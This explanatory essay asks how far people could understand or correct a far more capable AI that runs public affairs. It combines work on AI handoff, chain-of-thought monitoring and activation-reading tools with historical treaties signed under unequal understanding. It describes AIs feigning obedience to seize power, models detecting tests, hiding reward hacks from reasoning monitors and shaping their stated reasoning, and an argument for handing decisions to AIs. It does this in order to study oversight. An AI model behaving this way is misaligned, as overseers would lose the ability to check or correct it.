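# How Far Humans Could Understand or Check a Far More Capable AI That Managed Their Affairs

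## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Advanced AI may come to openly run much of a country's public and economic life, and to plan, calculate and organise far better than the people it works for. Several fields address how much those people would understand of what it did and what power they would keep to correct it. Computer scientists study how a weak supervisor can check a strong system. Political theorists have argued since Plato about rule by those who know best, and historians have records of strong states that governed weaker ones.

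Suppose a parliament puts an AI in charge of the national budget. The AI publishes every line, its forecasts and a log of its reasons, and answers any citizen's question in plain language. This year's budget closes the maternity ward in a small town, and a midwife there asks why. The AI replies that births in the district will fall by a third within ten years, that small wards have more accidents, and that the same money would save more lives in the ambulance service. She can check past births against the town register and read about accidents in small wards. But the ambulances are the better use of the money only if several thousand other budget lines stay as they are. Each of those lines has its own log, and all of them depend on a forecast from a model that no economist in the country can rebuild. She can learn a good deal about her ward but very little about whether the budget as a whole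 is sound or whom it favours.

Her power to change the budget is a separate matter. Legally, parliament can amend any line, and in the early years it did. Each time, the AI explained what harm the amendment would do, and that harm followed. Members now pass the budget unamended.

No government has gone that far. Russia's finance ministry is testing an AI agent that does the first check of other departments' spending requests and leaves unusual cases to a person, according to an interview with the finance scholar Olga Borisova in Infox.ru's *Минфин готовит ИИ к полноценной работе в бюджетном процессе* (2026). In Albania, an AI system named Diella holds the title of minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in November 2026 that Diella would oversee the drafting of tender specifications and the evaluation of bids, while people would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit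 të Përqendruar* from the government's Media and Information Agency.

### Insight, leverage and legitimacy

Insight is what the weaker party can find out and understand about the stronger party's actions and reasons. Leverage is the weaker party's power to change what the stronger party does. Legitimacy can mean either a ruler's right to rule or the belief among the ruled that the ruler has that right. People often confuse these two senses, but a ruler without the right can still create the belief through deception.

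In ordinary politics, people can understand what a government does without being able to influence it. The International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2025*, which compares how openly 82 countries handle public money, gave Côte d'Ivoire 55 points out of 100 for transparency and 6 for public participation. A patient Ivorian can learn a fair amount about the state's spending but has almost no formal way to influence it. The example is imperfect because 55 is below the 61 at which the Partnership considers that a government publishes enough, and the participation score leaves out elections. Still, the pattern is common enough that the Partnership used the title of its 2025 global report to say that transparency has advanced and accountability has not kept pace.

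People can also have leverage over a system they don't understand. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute compares six existing or proposed models for governing AI and observes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works inside. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device based only on injuries it has caused. This power is real but crude, because a parliament that switched off the budget AI would not know whether it had been right to do so or what to put in the budget instead.

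Legitimacy, in the sense of people believing that a ruler has the right to rule, is separate from insight and leverage. The subjects of an absolute monarch may believe that God chose him even though they know nothing of his accounts and cannot remove him. Townspeople under an occupying army may be able to read its orders on every wall and force it to give way with a general strike, yet hardly any of them would say that it has a right to be there.

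The budget AI is an example of open management, in which AI runs human affairs with people's knowledge. Much of the writing on dangerous AI is instead about an AI taking power by deceit. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, describes such a case from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he wrote with colleagues. The AIs feign obedience for months while chief executives and politicians go on arguing and issuing orders, which the AIs carry out. Nobody in that story advocates the outcome, but some writers do advocate open management. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should give AIs most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could surpass humans in virtue and intellect and could keep up with events that move too fast for human deliberation. A contributor to *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which the United States and China agree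 to slow AI down, likewise wrote that people should mostly be handing over to the AIs by the scenario's epilogue.

The two are harder to separate than their labels suggest, because openness about who rules doesn't determine how much people can learn about what the ruler does. For example, everyone may know that an AI writes the budget, but the AI may still slant its forecasts.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

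Kokotajlo's post of March 2026 divides the transfer of power to AI into two kinds. In a trust handoff, people let AI reach a position where it could do them great harm, so they depend on it choosing not to. In a decision handoff, people let AI make decisions, formally or just in practice, without humans scrutinizing each one.

Kokotajlo's small examples come from programming. Someone who lets an AI write most of a codebase, knowing that it could plant security holes no one would notice, has handed over trust. If they also stop choosing how to organise the files and press a key to accept whatever the AI suggests, they have made a decision handoff. For large examples, he returns to *AI 2027*. An AI called Agent-4 helps to run the security of its own network and is assigned to design its successor. From then on, a disloyal Agent-4 could plausibly end up controlling the world. In another branch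 of the story, in 2028, an AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart while a human committee oversees it. The committee may object but no longer does, because after each earlier objection the AI patiently explained and the members agreed that they had been wrong.

Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a grand vizier. The king has the legal power to overrule the vizier at any time. But to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes, an outsider should study the vizier's mind and ignore the king's. By that test, the parliament in the budget case has handed over its decisions without ever voting to do so, even though it keeps all its formal powers.

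Someone can want one kind of handoff without the other. A charity's board may be certain that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or resist dismissal, but still reject the candidate for having different values or a taste for risk. Conversely, Kokotajlo thinks AIs could decide everything important while other AIs and human monitors constrain them so tightly that they could not seize control, though he finds this hard to picture. He expects the people running AI programmes to hand over trust too early and decisions too late.

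A commenter under the post thought the idea of trust handoff was unclear. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet no one says shareholders have handed their trust to the workforce. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight exists and whether one AI holds power or many competing ones do. Kokotajlo conceded that the analogy made him dissatisfied with his own wording. The complaint seems right about trust handoff, since almost any large group could ruin the people who depend on it if all its members acted together. It is weaker against decision handoff, because the vizier test gives an observer something to look for.

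Another commenter asked about an "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision personally but bases each one on briefings from an AI. The budget case also involves relying on an AI for information. Parliament stopped amending the budget because its amendments did harm, and the figures that showed the harm came from the AI.

The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Handoff* (2026) lists other ways handoffs differ, including how many kinds of decision they cover and how easily people could reverse them. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, suggests that AIs might themselves return decisions to humans, for instance if they found that they could not make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability, and concludes that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in place. Keeping the institutions may not be enough if their staff are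 out of practice by then, for example if nobody in the finance ministry has drawn up a budget for twenty years.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Stastny, gives the most detailed account of when a handoff would be safe. They define deferring as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. One of them summarized the requirements in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. The AIs must be wise and competent even at open-ended tasks whose results are extremely hard to check, must actually be trying to do what people want on those tasks, and must not be seeking power for themselves. Greenblatt and Stastny add in the essay that the AIs should stay corrigible, meaning that they keep accepting correction from some human group or institution, and that humans should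 keep the long-run choices that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

Greenblatt and Stastny would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming, that is, feigning loyalty while they pursue other goals. People would not lose much by this, since AIs no smarter than the best human experts might already work more than thirty times as fast. These AIs need not be perfect at the start. If they are good enough, they will use their position to make the next generation more trustworthy, and each later generation will do the same. Greenblatt and Stastny put the chance that this goes well, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, at above 90%, with a question mark after the number. They also say that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that having more time would be much better.

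Under these conditions people by assumption can't check the AI's decisions, so they judge the AI itself beforehand, mostly by testing how it behaves. Such tests mislead if the AI is scheming or acts differently whenever it notices a test, but the essay largely leaves those problems for separate treatment. The midwife, for example, would stop trying to judge whether closing her ward was right and would instead ask for evidence that the AI has the competence and intentions people believe it has.

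Bentham's Bulldog also wants strong evidence against scheming and a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company. But the AIs in this proposal revise their own values through moral reflection, and may reach conclusions that most people reject. Greenblatt and Stastny would leave such questions to humans. So even people who favour some handoff to AI disagree over whether humans should keep their influence over the goals of policy.

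### Hidden reasons and reasons that no one could follow

The midwife's trouble with the forecast could have more than one cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasons are opaque when people could follow them but lack access to them, and incomprehensible when people could not follow them even with full access.

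COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque in this sense. Anyone with statistical training could have assessed the formula if its developer had not treated it as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges keep using the score, with written warnings about its limits, and the formula stayed secret. Opacity can therefore persist even when disclosure would cure it. Oversight works better for central banks. Few citizens can follow their reasoning, but legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation met its target, question the governor in public and appoint someone else next time.

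The budget AI has no trade secrets, so the difficulty of checking it must have another cause, possibly the volume of material to review. Rost's comparison includes the more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised. A reviewer can assess any one of them, but the whole collection strains the agency's staff. Publishing more information doesn't help an overseer in that position. A worse possibility is that the system changes its behaviour when inspected. Rost cites research in which leading AI models recognised safety tests with close to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers, so an evaluator with complete access to a model might still not know how it would act in use. Rost rated all six arrangements himself. The most capable systems in his sample also tend to have the weakest institutions around them, so we can't tell from his comparison whether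 capability or weak institutions cause the trouble.

Rost expects that humans would normally be completely unable to understand a ruler far more capable than any human. If such a system governs better because it performs mental operations that humans cannot, it would lose that advantage if it were held to reasons humans can follow. Kokotajlo also thinks that under an unrestrained race the AIs' work would be too complex for people to understand, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

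The argument holds for an advantage of that kind, but a capability gap can have other sources. The AIs that Greenblatt and Stastny would defer to are about as clever as the best human experts and owe much of their advantage to speed and numbers. If ten thousand such AI economists produced a budget overnight, a human economist might be able to follow every step. People would then need time, staff and a sensible way of choosing which steps to check. If no human could follow some of the steps, people would need a way to test the results without understanding the reasoning, which is much harder.

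### Dependent rule and what history can show

Although no society has had a machine ruler, many have lived under a foreign power. Some of their princes kept the throne while the foreign power's official ran the treasury, a position similar to that of Kokotajlo's child king.

In a protectorate, a weaker state keeps its own ruler while a stronger one takes charge of its defence and foreign relations, usually under a treaty. Indirect rule means governing a people through its own chiefs or princes under the stronger power's supervision, as British officials did through the emirs of Northern Nigeria. A mandate was a territory that the League of Nations assigned to one of the victors of the First World War, which had to report on it to the League every year. Trusteeship, in the broad sense, is rule over a people that the ruler declares to be for their benefit and for which it must answer to someone.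 The United Nations used the word for the system that replaced the mandates after 1945.

A historical case can show that a particular check worked and what it depended on, such as whether anyone on the weaker side could read the treaty or whether a court in the ruling country could bind the governor. It cannot give the probability that the same check would work on an AI, because historians can study only cases that left records, the rulers kept most of those records, and nobody can draw a random sample of empires. Rost says his six arrangements can reveal patterns but cannot establish causes, and the same is true of a dozen colonies.

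The peoples concerned differed in arms, organisation and information, not in innate intelligence, and the gap could narrow. Subjects learned the ruler's language, trained as lawyers in its schools and cited its own laws against it. They could do so because, in Rost's terms, ruler and ruled had comparable minds.

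## Agreements whose full terms only one side could read

Learning a stronger power's language takes years, and weaker peoples often had to sign agreements before they had learned it. In the nineteenth century, Britain made a treaty with Māori chiefs, and Italy made one with the ruler of Ethiopia. Each treaty was written in two languages, and the two texts differed on how much power the weaker party was giving up. The weaker party publicly agreed to one text, and the stronger government later relied on the other.

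### Waitangi, 1840

Captain William Hobson arrived in New Zealand in January 1840 with instructions to obtain sovereignty for Britain with the Māori chiefs' consent. James Busby, who already represented Britain there, had drafted a treaty by 3 February, and officials revised it. On the afternoon of 4 February, Hobson took the English text to Henry Williams, a missionary, and asked for a Māori version in time for a meeting with the chiefs the next day. Williams translated it overnight with his 21-year-old son Edward, who had grown up in the country. According to Te Papa's *The content of the Treaty of Waitangi*, Williams later described the task as matching the English words while "preserving entire the spirit and tenor of the Treaty".

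Only people on the British side checked the translation against the English. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* records that Busby asked for one change, to the word for the chiefs' confederation, and that Williams accepted it. Hobson presented the treaty to a gathering of 500 Māori and 200 Europeans, with missionaries interpreting. Williams spent much of that night discussing its meaning with the chiefs, and they began signing on 6 February. Nearly all the chiefs who signed, there and elsewhere over the following months, signed the Māori text.

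In Article 1 of the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs cede to the Queen "all the rights and powers of sovereignty". In the Māori text they give her kawanatanga, a word built on the Māori form of "governor". The scholar Hugh Kawharu later translated the Māori back into English to show how the chiefs would have understood it, and his version appears in the Waitangi Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text*. In his translation, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Treaty of Waitangi*, the chiefs give the Queen "the complete government over their land". That is a large grant, though it could still leave the chiefs in authority over their own people.

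Article 2 makes that reading much more natural. The English text guarantees Māori the possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property, and people can possess these things under someone else's government. The Māori text guarantees them tino rangatiratanga, which 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024) explains as independent and absolute authority. It covers taonga katoa, which the Treaty Resource Centre's *Comparing Māori Text and English Version of the Treaty* (2019) translates as "all treasures". On land sales, the English text gives the Queen the exclusive right to buy any land that Māori wish to sell, while the Treaty Resource Centre summarises the Māori text as providing for voluntary sales through the Queen's agent.

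Some of the chiefs had signed a declaration of independence in 1835, which Williams also translated and which used rangatiratanga to mean "independence". A chief who remembered that document could reasonably conclude in 1840 that Article 2 protected his independence, even though Article 1 of the English text took it away. Many scholars think that kawanatanga meant a limited authority, mainly over British settlers. The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that hears Māori claims against the government, agreed in 2014 that the chiefs had never ceded sovereignty.

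Historians still disagree about whether Williams mistranslated on purpose. *Treaty of Waitangi* cites Paul Moon and Sabine Fenton, who hold that he was fluent in Māori and worded the two texts so that each side would accept its own. His motive was his belief that Māori would be better off under British rule. According to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history site, he may have chosen some words to win agreement. The site also reports that he went over the treaty with the chiefs for much of a night and then proposed no changes, which some people take as a sign that he did not think the Māori text was seriously misleading.

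His silence is weak evidence, because a man who had deliberately chosen ambiguous words would also have left them alone. Haste explains some of the translation's problems, but it explains the choice of rangatiratanga less well, since Williams had known for five years what the word could mean. No transcript exists of what he told the chiefs that night, and NZHistory suggests that his spoken explanation may have mattered more at the time than the differences between the written texts. Spoken assurances could also mislead, as they did in 1888 with the Rudd Concession, a mining grant in southern Africa.

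The difference between the texts came to light gradually. Arguments about the terms began soon after the signing and contributed to the New Zealand Wars, fought on and off from 1845 to 1872. Afterwards the government mostly ignored the treaty, and in 1877 a court called it "a simple nullity". Settlements under the treaty began only in the early 1990s.

### Wuchale, 1889

Emperor Yohannes IV of Ethiopia died in March 1889. Menelik, who claimed the throne, feared a rival claim from the late emperor's son and thought Italian support would strengthen him. The Italians wanted to secure their hold in the region, according to TheCollector. On 2 May, Menelik and the Italian envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli, signed a treaty at Menelik's camp in Wuchale.

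Antonelli had brought a draft from Rome whose Article 17 obliged Menelik to deal with other governments through Italy. *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (Giglio, 1964) reconstructs the negotiation. Antonelli had permission to change or drop the article. When he raised it, Menelik refused to accept an obligation, and they agreed that going through Italy would be optional. The Amharic text recorded this correctly, but Antonelli, who gave more weight to the spoken agreement than to the written text, left the Italian wording unchanged.

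The Amharic text says that Menelik "can use" the Italian government for his business with other powers, in an English rendering given in *Treaty of Wuchale*, while the Italian text says that he must. Article 19 made both texts equally official, and the parties declared that the two agreed perfectly. Horn Affairs' *Text of Wuchale Treaty* (2011) dates King Umberto of Italy's ratification of the treaty at Monza to 29 September.

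Italy then sent its own version to the other European powers, and most of them accepted it. Menelik found out through an exchange of letters with Queen Victoria, according to a book review in *Thought Provokers*, on Logan Cochrane's blog. His version allowed him to write to her directly, but her government had been using the Italian version, which did not. Italy tried to settle the matter with him and failed.

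Sources disagree about whether the discrepancy was deliberate. Zantana's *Treaty of Wuchale* attributes it to a mistranslated verb and names the translator as Yosef Negusie, an Ethiopian. That fits badly with Giglio's account, in which the Amharic was the accurate record and Antonelli left an obligation in the Italian text that he knew Menelik had refused. Giglio nevertheless thought that the Italian government had no plan for a protectorate and had wanted only to be Menelik's postman, to gain more influence than other countries. The book reviewed by Cochrane treats the question as unresolved, though it finds that the evidence points towards a deliberate Italian act. The Italian side could have been careless in May and opportunistic in the autumn. Whatever Antonelli intended, the Italian government later claimed that Article 17 made Ethiopia its protectorate, as *The Protectorate Paragraph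 of the Wichale Treaty* (Rubenson, 1964) describes.

Menelik rejected the claim, diplomacy failed, and Italy went to war. His army defeated the Italians at Adwa on 1 March 1896 (Afrolegends, *Treaty of Wuchale*, 2016). The next year Britain negotiated with him directly. In the text of the agreement kept by the British foreign ministry, the FCDO, Menelik signs in his own name and promises to stop weapons from crossing his territory to the Mahdists, whom Britain was fighting in Sudan.

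### Why Menelik could act on what he learned

Both weaker parties had a text in their own language, so that alone cannot explain why Menelik succeeded. Their texts did give each of them a claim. Article 19 prevented Italy from arguing that only the Italian text counted, and people now cite the Māori text to argue that the chiefs kept their authority. But for most of the time since it was signed, no one with power over the New Zealand government was willing to enforce the Māori text.

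Menelik also corresponded with people outside his relationship with Italy, including Queen Victoria. She had no particular wish to help him, but Italy had told him one thing and her government another, and the discrepancy came out when the two wrote to each other. The chiefs at Waitangi heard the treaty explained mostly by missionaries interpreting for Hobson, and Britain had not shown the English text to any foreign court that might write to them about it.

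Knowing about the difference would have done Menelik little good without an army. Māori also fought, in some places for years, but could not force the government back to the Māori text. With only two cases, and all the advantages in one of them, it's hard to say how much knowledge and military strength each contributed. The order of events suggests that the letters mainly gave Menelik time, since Italy would have revealed its reading sooner or later by trying to enforce it, and that his army allowed him to refuse.

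Someone who relies on an AI is in a similar position to the chiefs when they signed. That person has an account in their own language and needs to know whether it matches what the AI is working from.

### An AI's written reasons

Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that decisions made during development could easily spoil it.

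Google has since reported a case of the second problem. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training by a shortcut that its trainers did not intend, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

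An overseer who only counted mentions of cheating in the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, but judging by the solutions, it had risen. If the 26% is a fair measure of how much the model hacked, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run that Google examined, mentions stayed roughly constant once the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, so the penalty itself probably caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

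This was one small run, not part of any model Google released, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But the run does show that a stated account can gradually stop matching the conduct it is supposed to explain without anyone intending it. Historians need to know what Williams intended before they can blame him, but the chiefs would have been misled either way, and so would a person reading that model's reasoning.

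Some models can also shape their written reasoning when asked to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of that ability, and that no one knew this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet. A model with such control could in principle write whatever an overseer hoped to read, though Cheng's comparison doesn't show that any model has done so.

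A model may also write down less of its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jack Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), likewise expects that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI could get worse as the technology develops. If a model gives no reason for what it did, an overseer has nothing to compare with the real reason and would need some other record of the model's actions.

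### Translating a model's internal activity

The model itself contains another record. As a language model processes text, it represents what it is working on as long lists of numbers called activations. People can copy these numbers out but cannot read them. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) presented a way to turn them into ordinary prose.

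Their method uses two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average over many activations, the score is

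$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

which stands for "fraction of variance explained". A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means that the pair did no better than guessing the average every time. The pairs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have included things that the models did not write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the descriptions contained signs that the model suspected a test, though it never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use by people who had agreed to share their data. The low rate in ordinary use is reassuring about the tool, since real conversations should raise fewer suspicions than tests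 do, but the higher rates are a reason to trust the tests less.

Anthropic also tested the tool on a harder problem. For the test, its researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. They then asked an automated auditor to find the motive without seeing the data that had produced it. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time with other tools and 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, so even with the descriptions it failed in at least 85% of its attempts.

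The descriptions can also be wrong. Some include details that never appeared in the conversation, which a reader can catch by checking it. False statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch because there is nothing to compare them with. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

This weakness follows from how the training works, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The score depends only on the rebuilt numbers, so the text in the middle need not be true or even readable. The researchers first train the copies on Claude's summaries of text so that they start out writing sensible prose. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an experiment that corrupted this first step in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having Claude write false statements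 about each text instead of good guesses. After training, this pair scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a pair trained normally, although 99.3% of the statements in its descriptions were implausible. Even in the normal pair, the share of plausible statements fell during training from 21% to 7.6%.

This kind of check would have the same problem with treaties. Suppose Hobson had asked Edward Williams to translate his father's Māori text back into English. Edward had helped choose kawanatanga as the word for "sovereignty", so he would probably have turned it back into "sovereignty", and the translation would have passed even though the chiefs would have taken kawanatanga to mean something else. Translating a text back shows that the two translators understand each other, but it doesn't show how the people signing it will understand it.

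The Qwen experiment used a dated model and a fifth of the usual training data, and Anthropic's tool does better. The post reports that on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the tool's statements about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of its statements about details were. Yet its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than the small model's. A high score therefore doesn't reliably show that a description is true.

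Lindsey reported in the December update that Anthropic's interpretability team had found its earlier goal, a full account of how neural networks work, difficult to reach. Turning internal activity into text is going better, and the company now runs monitors based on such tools on its models in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tool described in May also writes hundreds of tokens (pieces of words) for every activation it reads, too many to cover a whole training run. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation, a set of small detectors for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Such detectors can run in real time, but they find only what they were trained to find.

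### Honest summaries and missing concepts

Even an honest translator who has the whole text may fail to convey its meaning. Suppose Williams was completely honest. The British used "sovereignty" to mean a single final authority over everyone in a territory. Each Māori chief held authority over his own people and land, and no one stood above all the chiefs, so the word had no direct equivalent, as the Waikato Regional Council's *Meaning of the Treaty* points out. Any short Māori term would have reminded the chiefs of something they already knew, such as a governor. Williams could have believed his text was faithful, and the chiefs could have believed they understood it, with nothing in the conversation to warn either of them.

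Asking about a particular case might have worked better than asking for a definition, which would not have helped much because Williams would have had to give it in the same vocabulary. A chief could have asked, for example, whether the governor's court could hang a Māori who killed another Māori in the chief's own village. Under the English text it could, and a chief who heard that answer would have learned more about sovereignty than from any single word for it.

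The same thing could happen between an AI and the midwife whose ward it closed. Suppose the forecast behind the budget depends on a pattern in the data that no economist has named. The AI tells her that the ward is closing because of "falling demand", the nearest phrase in English and not a lie. She concludes that the ward would be safe if more families moved to the town. But the pattern may have little to do with the number of families, in which case the ward would close anyway. To find out, she would have to ask what the AI would do if fifty families arrived next year, and later see whether it did that.

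Natural language autoencoders also have this limit, because every description has to use words that people already use. A score between 0.6 and 0.8 means that a fifth to two fifths of the variation in the activations is unexplained. The score does not show whether the unexplained part is noise or something English has no word for.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test closer to the question about the killer. While Claude was completing a rhyme, the description of its activity suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the related words, converted the edited description back into numbers and fed the difference into the model. This steering worked about half the time, and the model's most common endings became "mouse" and "house". In the cases where it worked, the word in the description corresponded to something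 the model was using. But the researchers already knew what a rabbit was and could recognise the result at once.

Māori came to understand what the British meant by sovereignty largely by seeing governors exercise it. People might learn an AI's unfamiliar concepts the same way, if a human mind can grasp them at all, but they would be learning from decisions that had already taken effect.

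## Advisers, interpreters and agents taken from the stronger side

People who cannot judge a stronger party themselves can hire someone who can. But anyone with the necessary knowledge usually comes from the stronger side, or has spent years there, and may share its interests. Siam, Qing China and the Matabele kingdom in southern Africa all relied on such people in the late nineteenth century, with very different results.

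### Lobengula and the Rudd Concession

Lobengula, king of the Matabele in what is now Zimbabwe, could not read, but he had a careful way of checking written agreements. One white resident of his capital, Bulawayo, translated his words and wrote them down, and a different one later translated the paper back to him. He put his mark on it only when he was satisfied that it matched what he had said. This was a better check than asking the first translator to confirm his own work, but both men came from the same small group of foreigners, many of whom wanted something from the king.

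In September 1888 three agents of the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, led by Charles Rudd, arrived to ask Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, for the sole right to mine in his country. Rhodes wanted a signed concession so that the British government would grant him a royal charter, under which his company could occupy the region. The king called in Charles Helm to interpret, a missionary who had lived near Bulawayo since 1875 and had won his confidence. Helm took him through the draft several times, and the king marked it on 30 October. Rudd's group promised him £100 a month, 1,000 rifles with 100,000 cartridges, and a steamboat on the Zambezi or £500 instead. In return, the king gave them control of all the minerals in the kingdom and the power to do whatever they thought necessary to extract them.

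According to Helm, Rudd had also promised aloud to bring in no more than ten white men, to dig nowhere near the towns and to obey the king's laws. The paper contained none of these promises. Lobengula treated them as part of the bargain, and even an exact translation of the paper would not have shown him that they had no legal force. An adviser could have told him this, but Helm instead certified on the document that he had fully explained it.

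Historians disagree about Helm's motives. Stanlake Samkange held that Rhodes was paying him. John Galbraith found evidence that Rhodes tried to bribe Helm, but none that Rhodes succeeded. He thought Helm favoured the concession because it might open the Matabele to Christianity. If Galbraith is right, the king could have inspected Helm's accounts and found no payment from Rhodes.

The king's other advisers gave him similar advice. John Moffat, a missionary turned British official, told him that one large company would be easier to manage than many small ones. Sidney Shippard, a senior official and an old friend of Rhodes, visited in October and told him that the Queen supported Rudd's backers. None of these three advisers would have lost anything if the advice was bad, though their agreement made it sound more reliable.

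Other white residents, many of them rival concession-hunters, told the king the opposite. In January 1889 one of them, William Tainton, translated a newspaper report for him and added claims of his own, including that Rudd's group could bring in an army and depose the king. Helm read the concession aloud again and pointed out that it said no such thing. The king suspended the concession and ordered an inquiry. Helm was right about the text, but what happened five years later was closer to what Tainton had made up.

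At the inquiry in March, the king's counsellors, the indunas, questioned Helm at length. Two fellow missionaries contradicted him on whether anyone could buy such rights so cheaply in other countries, and the indunas concluded that somebody was lying. The most useful testimony came from William Mzisi, an African from the Cape who had been to the diamond fields at Kimberley. He said that mining would take thousands of men, and he asked how anyone could dig for gold without taking the land it lay in. Because he had seen mines, he could say what the concession would lead to without interpreting its wording.

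Lobengula also looked for advice outside Bulawayo. In December 1888 he sent two indunas, Babayane and Mshete, to London to find out whether the Queen existed and to ask for her counsel. He chose Edward Maund, whose employers in London wanted the same minerals as Rhodes, to escort them. That rivalry was the best guarantee of Maund's help that the king could get, but it ended about a month later, in January, when Rhodes proposed a merger and Maund's employers welcomed it. The British High Commissioner at the Cape, who had been telling London that the envoys were not really indunas, then reported that they were headmen after all and let them sail.

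In London the envoys met the Queen and found some good advice. On 11 March 1889, according to Hansard, the official record of debates, Joseph Chamberlain asked whether ministers would warn Lobengula about a bargain that reportedly sold the minerals of a territory the size of Italy for £1,200 a year and some rifles. The colonial under-secretary, Baron de Worms, told the House of Commons that the government would recommend that the king not give anyone a monopoly (Hansard, 15 March). But he also said that Britain could only advise (Hansard, 26 March). When a member asked whether the interpreter had mistranslated the concession, de Worms answered that he had no official information and could not tell whether the king's notice of suspension was genuine. In the same reply, he suggested uniting all valid concessions under one control (Hansard, 2 April). In October the government gave Rhodes's company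 its charter.

Rhodes had meanwhile been cutting off the king's other sources of advice, as Cary describes in *Jameson and Lobengula 1889-90* (1977). He had won over most of the concession-hunters at Bulawayo by promising them smaller concessions under Rudd's, so they would now lose out if Rudd's failed. Moffat rebuked three traders who had witnessed a letter of protest from the king to the Queen, and told them that such letters should go through him. Leander Starr Jameson, a doctor whom Rhodes sent to Bulawayo that October, treated the king's gout with morphia and urged him to regard Moffat as the British government's only spokesman.

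On 18 October Lobengula compared the original concession with his copy, and they matched. He still denied having understood that he was giving away all the gold, and said he had meant to grant one hole to dig in. Cary thought the real issue was what Lobengula had understood, and that his demand to compare the two papers suited Rhodes perfectly. Two weeks later Jameson wrote that he had spoken freely to Helm, who agreed with Moffat that Rhodes could never work peaceably beside the Matabele and that the sooner the fight was over the better. Jameson had reason to send his superiors encouraging news and may have exaggerated, but he was using Helm to carry messages to the king at about the same time. The company occupied Mashonaland, the east of the region, in 1890 and conquered Matabeleland in 1893 and 1894.

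### Siam and the Chinese customs

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies and needed people who understood European law. In 1892 King Chulalongkorn made Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns his general adviser. Rolin-Jaequemyns was a Belgian lawyer and former interior minister who had helped to found the Institute of International Law. He knew the rules that Britain and France claimed to follow, and Belgium had no colony near Siam and no prospect of one. He also stood to lose his reputation among European lawyers if he betrayed a client.

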